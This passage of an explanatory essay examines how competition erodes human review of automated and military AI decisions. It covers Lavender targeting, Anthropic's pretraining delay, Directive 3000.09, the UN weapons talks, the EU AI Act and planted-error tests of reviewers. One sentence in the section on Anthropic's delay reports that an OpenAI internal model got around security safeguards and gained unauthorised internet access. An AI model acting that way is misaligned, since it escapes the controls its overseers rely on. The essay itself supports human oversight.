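c counts only the losses a side bears itself, as in the earlier example of a firm that pays only part of the losses from its errors. A court can therefore raise c above 1 by making a firm pay a larger share, without slowing the machine or persuading the rival. For armies at war, c consists mostly of their own losses, such as friendly aircraft shot down, and any political damage from killing civilians.

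#### Verification

In the original game, two rivals who meet only once gain nothing from being able to check on each other, because each does better by dropping approval whatever the other does. Checking can help if the rivalry continues. Suppose both agree to keep approval, and each will drop it permanently if it discovers that the other has cheated. A cheater gains one point a month until discovered and loses one point a month afterwards. Over 24 months, the cheater gains overall only if the cheating stays hidden for more than 12.

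Verification fails if one side can cheat and win outright before the other finds out, because it is then too late to respond. Human approval is also unusually hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they would need a rival's internal records to learn whether an officer examined a target for 20 minutes or 20 seconds. The rival could keep a person at every console, as the agreement required, but give that person no time to think.

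### Does cheaper prediction make judgement more valuable?

In the game, human approval is mainly a delay. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes people more important in war. They describe AI as a cheap way to make predictions, such as how likely a truck is to be a missile launcher. A decision also requires judgement, which they define as deciding what matters and how much. When prediction becomes cheaper, armies use more of it, and the judgement that goes with it becomes more valuable, just as cheaper coffee raises the demand for milk.

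Suppose a vision program says that a truck is a launcher with probability p. If hitting a launcher is worth B and hitting a civilian truck does harm H, an attack is justified only if

**p × B > (1 − p) × H**

If H is nine times B, p must be above 90 percent. A better program gives a better value of p, but it can't determine how bad it is to kill a civilian.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to undermine the predictions by hiding, feeding the machine false data or acting in ways its data don't cover. They think automation works best where data are good and goals are clear, as in much of logistics, and worst in command and strategy, where data are usually poor and goals unclear. An army that relies on AI would therefore need more people to collect data, interpret it and argue about aims.

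This is a good reason to doubt that machines will make people useless in war, but it doesn't show that operators will still be needed. A commander can set the 90 percent threshold once and apply it to 10,000 trucks. Fewer people then exercise judgement, even though it has become more valuable. According to the officers, commanders did much the same when they lowered the score that Lavender required.

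Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before language models could draft whole plans. Any plan contains implicit trade-offs, and a tired commander may accept them along with the rest of the plan. If so, the machine has begun to supply judgement too, even though nobody intended it to.

### People inside machine-speed decisions

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. They argue that people who must approve decisions at machine speed make the whole system worse. The title refers to a television comedy in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they hide chocolates in their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

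Hill and Gerras accept for the sake of argument that people may make better decisions than machines when they have enough time. But in a fast war between well-equipped armies, decisions would arrive faster than people could make them. Each delay would leave later recommendations more out of date, and everyone who might help would be just as busy. Officers would then find ways to clear the backlog:

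- They might bundle many small recommendations into one approval, without knowing what each contains.
- They might accept whatever the machine recommends.
- They might change its settings without permission, for example by letting it handle more cases alone or by hiding details from the screen.

All of these formally keep a human in the loop. The last may be the most dangerous because other parts of the system rely on the original settings, and the people using those parts don't know the settings have changed.

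The essay reports no original experiment, and part of its evidence comes from the Lavender case. But some of this behaviour has since appeared in civilian work. Claude Code users approved almost every prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, although users were allowed to change that setting.

Hill and Gerras also cite research in which people judged job applicants less capable of complex thought and emotion when told that an algorithm had selected them. If soldiers react to targets the same way, having a person approve the machine's choices may bring less compassion than its supporters hope.

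In the game's terms, Hill and Gerras claim that c is negative in this kind of war, because a hurried person adds errors instead of preventing them. Keeping human approval would then be a mistake even without a rival. Their argument is persuasive for decisions that must be made in seconds, but it doesn't support their broader conclusion that weapons which kill without human intervention are "probably inevitable". The army that used Lavender, their main military example, could have slowed the process or added reviewers.

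### Anthropic's six-week delay

An unusually public test of the competition claim came on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no security incident prompted the decision.

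*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic accepted the delay without a promise that its rivals would do the same, so competition did leave it a choice.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company can do this despite competition because responsible practices attract recruits and customers. Rivals then copy the practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees join because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. In the game, the added recruits and customers are a reward r for keeping the slow step, which is the better choice if c + r > 1. Amodei also writes that commercial pressure in the other direction is "very real".

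*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened, even though it was pausing a release and moving more than 100 further employees from building models to safety and security work. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors judged these decisions, especially for shares that had been on the market for less than two weeks. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion from investors, so it could survive a slow quarter that a small rival might not.

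*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. This case fits the game more simply, because OpenAI had just seen the harm an error might do.

Anthropic postponed one training run by six weeks but continued the rest of its research, so the delay may have very little effect on what AI can do. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

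Amodei also announced an experiment that may matter more, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Separately, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

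| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| Longer wait after each new model | 60–90 days: AI research about 2 months later, nearly all office work 3.5–5 months later | 60 days: superintelligence 126 days later |

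The waits have more effect than the single delay because they apply to every new model. They still add only months of delay, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

Critics wanted far more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop. Amodei rejects stopping, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. So he accepts competition as an argument against a full stop, but not against a six-week delay.

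The small estimated effect also makes the delay weaker evidence against the claim that competition forces people out. If Anthropic lost only a few days of progress, its competitive position suffered little, and a company can keep many human steps that slow it so slightly. A better test would be whether Anthropic kept a delay in place even when it let a rival visibly overtake the company.

Outsiders also have trouble telling a real delay from an ordinary gap between training runs. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would use its computers for the next stage of their training. In September Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions to slow down. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly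 the same access as employees. These evaluators could probably answer the reader's question if they are allowed to publish what they find.

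## 2012 to 2026: rules and designs meant to preserve human control

If every competitor gains by dropping a slow human check, a rule that binds them all could keep the check in place. Governments have worked on several such rules since 2012. Most deal with whether a person is present and has the power to intervene, and much less with how much time that person gets or how to tell whether they can do the job.

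### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Both versions require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The department exempts some supervised weapons from this review, including those that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one.

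*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that American officials chose the word "judgment" because they thought "control" might imply constant human input. A US delegation told UN experts that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve a weapon's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment". Critics make the same complaint about the reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's recommendations. But the delegation concluded that people can exercise judgment beforehand, in how they design, test and set up an automated weapon.

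That is a reasonable position for a weapon that can attack only radars in an empty stretch of sea. But the directive sets no minimum for what counts as "appropriate." The US government holds that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and the department itself decides what is right in each case. The directive does require training, controls that a trained operator can readily understand, and weapons that stop or request further input when they cannot carry out an attack as intended. It covers weapons, so decision-support software such as Maven falls largely outside it.

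The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the government had published no new version by late September, according to 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force. A law would protect operators more firmly than a directive, which the department can rewrite by itself.

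### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed "meaningful human control" in 2013 as a standard that a treaty could apply to every attack. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out its requirements in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users must have accurate information about the weapon, the aim and the surroundings, and must be able to judge and intervene in time. Somebody must also be accountable.

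This covers more of an operator's needs than the American phrase, including time. But it doesn't specify how many seconds, so a state could call almost any interval timely. In *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026), Laurent Gisel, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says people trust machines more when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, as soldiers usually are. Two minutes might therefore be enough time in an exercise but not in the third week of a war.

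In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave meaningful human control a philosophical definition with two conditions. First, the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it and to the relevant facts in its environment. Second, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

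A person could approve every shot without either condition being met, and a weapon could meet both with nobody watching it, since the responsible person might be a designer. The definition explains well why a person's presence is not enough, but is little help to anyone who wants to keep an operator at the console.

### The UN talks of 2026

The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. The December 2025 draft by the convention's expert group called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025). By August 2026 the draft was more specific. It let only humans change a weapon's targets and mission, and it required that people be able to deactivate the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep both measures. The draft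 also required that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to ICRC (2026).

States then bargained over the wording. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains why he deleted a paragraph that dealt partly with manufacturing. Some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Switzerland warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. The chair moved the paragraphs on the human role to an informal session that evening.

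The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats pushed through further cuts to the text on the last day. They removed a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). 谭 adds that the requirements for predictable and reliable operation were also removed. Each country had about ten lawyers, who changed the text faster than smaller delegations could review the changes.

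The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, its chair later told a United Nations committee. The wording on the human role had changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" to apply to both nouns. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey's delegate said in another transcript that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

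In November the convention's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. On 21 November the states gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaigners' count of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

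The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted it. It is not currently binding. Even the deleted requirement would have been weak unless it had also defined what counts as a review, because an officer who approved a name after 20 seconds could have claimed to comply.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

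US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

Bessent's version would keep a person "involved", but that word could describe an officer who examines each target or a president who orders the campaign. The Chinese phrase covers AI in general, not military decisions specifically. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House put in writing that Xi and President Biden had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is easier to tell what would break that promise because it concerns one specific decision, but it also came with no inspections.

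### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further than these talks by passing a binding law, the AI Act, though it exempts military systems. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses credit or forms a safety component of a medical device. Makers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

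Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. It requires makers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency, though the research on instructions and training suggests that awareness alone does little to reduce it. A stricter clause covers systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

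The Act does not set a minimum review time. An employer could give a trained recruiter full power to overrule a ranking program but send them 2,000 applications a day, leaving about 14 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. A regulator could argue that such oversight is not effective or that the recruiter lacks the necessary support, but nobody knows yet how courts would decide.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

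| Rule | Presence | Authority | Review time | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Not for every attack | "Appropriate" judgement | No minimum | Training and clear controls |
| Meaningful human control (proposed) | Someone must be accountable | Power to intervene | "Timely", with no figure | Accurate information |
| UN expert report, 2026 | Nothing binding | Nothing binding | Nothing binding | Nothing binding |
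| US–China talks, 2026 | Yes, by Bessent's spoken account | Unclear | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, and two people for remote identification | Power to overrule and stop | No minimum | Competence and training |

### Green's objection and a reply

All these rules assume that people can oversee the machines. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found that assumption unsupported. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people mostly cannot perform the checks these policies depend on. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and they often make the result worse when they overrule it.

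Green also argues that such a rule can do harm by reassuring the public, which lets an agency adopt a faulty or controversial system that it might otherwise have had to defend. In 2016, for instance, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a criminal risk score whose formula was a trade secret, partly because the judges remained free to disregard it. When a decision goes wrong, the agency and the software's maker can blame the person who approved it. In the 2019 paper "Moral Crumple Zones," Madeleine Clare Elish named such a person after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

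One reply is that even a weak check assigns responsibility. If a named official must sign, a court or a journalist has somebody to question, and the official has a reason to ask for more time. Lawmakers can also strengthen an existing rule more easily than they can create a new one. The EU's highest court strengthened an existing rule in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A case is no longer exempt from the law just because a lender's employee passes the score along.

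Suppose an agency that processes claims by hand wrongly rejects 600 a year. New software would wrongly reject 1,000, and human reviewers would catch 100 of those errors. The reply to Green's objection is strongest if the agency was going to buy the software anyway, because the review then spares 100 people. The objection itself is strongest if lawmakers approved the software only because they were promised the review, because 300 more people a year then wrongly lose their claims than before.

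Responsibility also has to fall on someone who can change the conditions. A reviewer given 14 seconds per case can do little about the workload except resign, but the manager who set it could hire more people. Green proposes to put the burden on institutions, so that an agency would have to justify the algorithm and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead. This would make the reply much more convincing, because the oversight would have to be shown to work before anyone relied on it.

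### Measures and the evidence for them

Regulators and researchers have tried most of the practical remedies somewhere, often in work without AI.

Nursing provides good evidence for minimum staffing rules. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland required many hospital wards to have at least one nurse for every four patients by day and one for every seven at night. Matthew McHugh and colleagues (2021) compared 27 hospitals under the rule with 28 others. The odds that a patient died within 30 days fell by 11 percent in the hospitals under the rule and did not fall in the others. Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the extra nurses. The state did not choose the hospitals at random, and nurses do much more than review decisions, but the result shows that a legal minimum can pay for itself. No such minimum protected the civilian-harm staff whom the Pentagon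 cut before the Minab strike.

American rules limit the rate at which laboratory technicians check cervical smears for cancer. Congress passed a law in 1988 after press reports about rushed laboratories that missed cancers, and the rules under it cap each technician at 100 slides a day. Machines later began to pick out the parts of a slide worth looking at, and the US Food and Drug Administration allowed technicians using one of these machines to check up to 200 slides a day. In 2013 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology called that limit extremely high, warned that technicians might miss more abnormal slides, and recommended no more than 70 a day. The machine had led regulators to accept a faster pace, as predicted in step three of the argument.

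In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people who took manual control of an automated task for ten minutes in the middle of a session were better afterwards at noticing when the automation failed. This was a gain in attention over an hour, so it doesn't prove that practice preserves a skill for years. The Boeing 747 pilots' trouble with navigation suggests that practice should cover the thinking the machine has taken over as well as the handling.

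Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first, with 199 participants. As a group, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than simple explanations did, although people liked them less. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help, and those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. The method therefore makes people more independent of the AI, which helps only if their own judgement is good enough.

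The evidence for rotating operators is mixed. Mackworth's participants recovered after a half-hour break, and EU rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time. In British breast screening, two radiologists usually read a batch of scans in the same order, so they may tire at the same point. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) reversed the order for one reader in a trial with nearly 1.2 million women. But detection did not fall as a batch went on, and reversing the order did not change how many cancers the pair found. Frequent rotation may do little for skilled people who control their own pace.

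Strong evidence for separating reviewers from output goals comes from another field, pollution auditing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and their work was checked with repeat measurements. They were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. The experiment introduced these changes together, so it can't show which one mattered most. An analyst whose superiors want more targets approved is in much the same position as an auditor chosen and paid by the factory.

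| Measure | Mainly protects | Efficiency given up |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum staffing | Presence and review time | Wages on quiet days, when fewer people would do |
| Limit on decision rate | Review time | Any output above the limit |
| Regular manual practice | Ability | Slower or less accurate work while the machine is off |
| Own judgement first | Independent judgement | Most of the time the machine's advice would have saved |
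| Planted errors | Attention, and knowledge of how good it is | Hours spent on invented cases |
| Rotation | Attention | Handovers, and training for more people |
| No output targets | Authority in practice | Fewer decisions per reviewer |

### A planted-error test

In the planted-error test that Ghanem recommends, the supervisor has to make sure that no faulty case takes effect if the reviewer approves it. Airports plant errors with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The test gives

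**catch rate = planted errors caught ÷ errors planted**

A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 errors has an observed catch rate of 60 percent. The true rate, the share the reviewer would catch over thousands of similar cases, may be quite different. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20), or about 11 percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 36 to 81 percent, so the reviewer could be missing most errors or catching four out of five.

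More cases narrow the range, at a price. The last column assumes that a proper review takes 20 minutes.

| Errors planted | Caught | 95 percent interval | Review time used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 36–81% | 6.7 hours |
| 100 | 60 | 50–70% | 33 hours |
| 400 | 240 | 55–65% | 133 hours |

The uncertainty about the catch rate also affects estimates of how many real errors were missed. If the same reviewer found 30 real errors last year, a catch rate of 60 percent would mean there were about 50 and 20 were missed. A rate of 81 percent would mean only seven were missed, and a rate of 36 percent would mean 53 were. A manager who reports "about 20 missed errors" based on a test with 20 planted ones is claiming far too much precision.

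Small tests are just as poor at showing decline. If the reviewer catches nine of 20 the next year, the score drops from 60 to 45 percent, but someone whose true rate is still 60 percent will score that low or lower about one time in eight. An employer should not discipline anyone over such a result. Pooling results from ten reviewers with 20 cases each gives a fair estimate of the team's catch rate, though not of any one member's. The Claude Code experiment on approval fatigue had more than 1,000 planted commands, enough to estimate the overall catch rate to within about two percentage points.

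The test also needs cases without errors, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 20 errors. The planted errors have to resemble the machine's real ones, because crude mistakes are easier to catch than plausible ones and would inflate the catch rate.

Planting errors also changes the attention it is meant to measure. Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues (2005) had volunteers look for tools in pictures of cluttered bags. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30 percent when only one bag in 100 did. Planted errors make errors more common, so they probably make reviewers more alert to real ones too. An organisation that plants errors for one month a year will therefore overestimate how alert its reviewers are in the other eleven.
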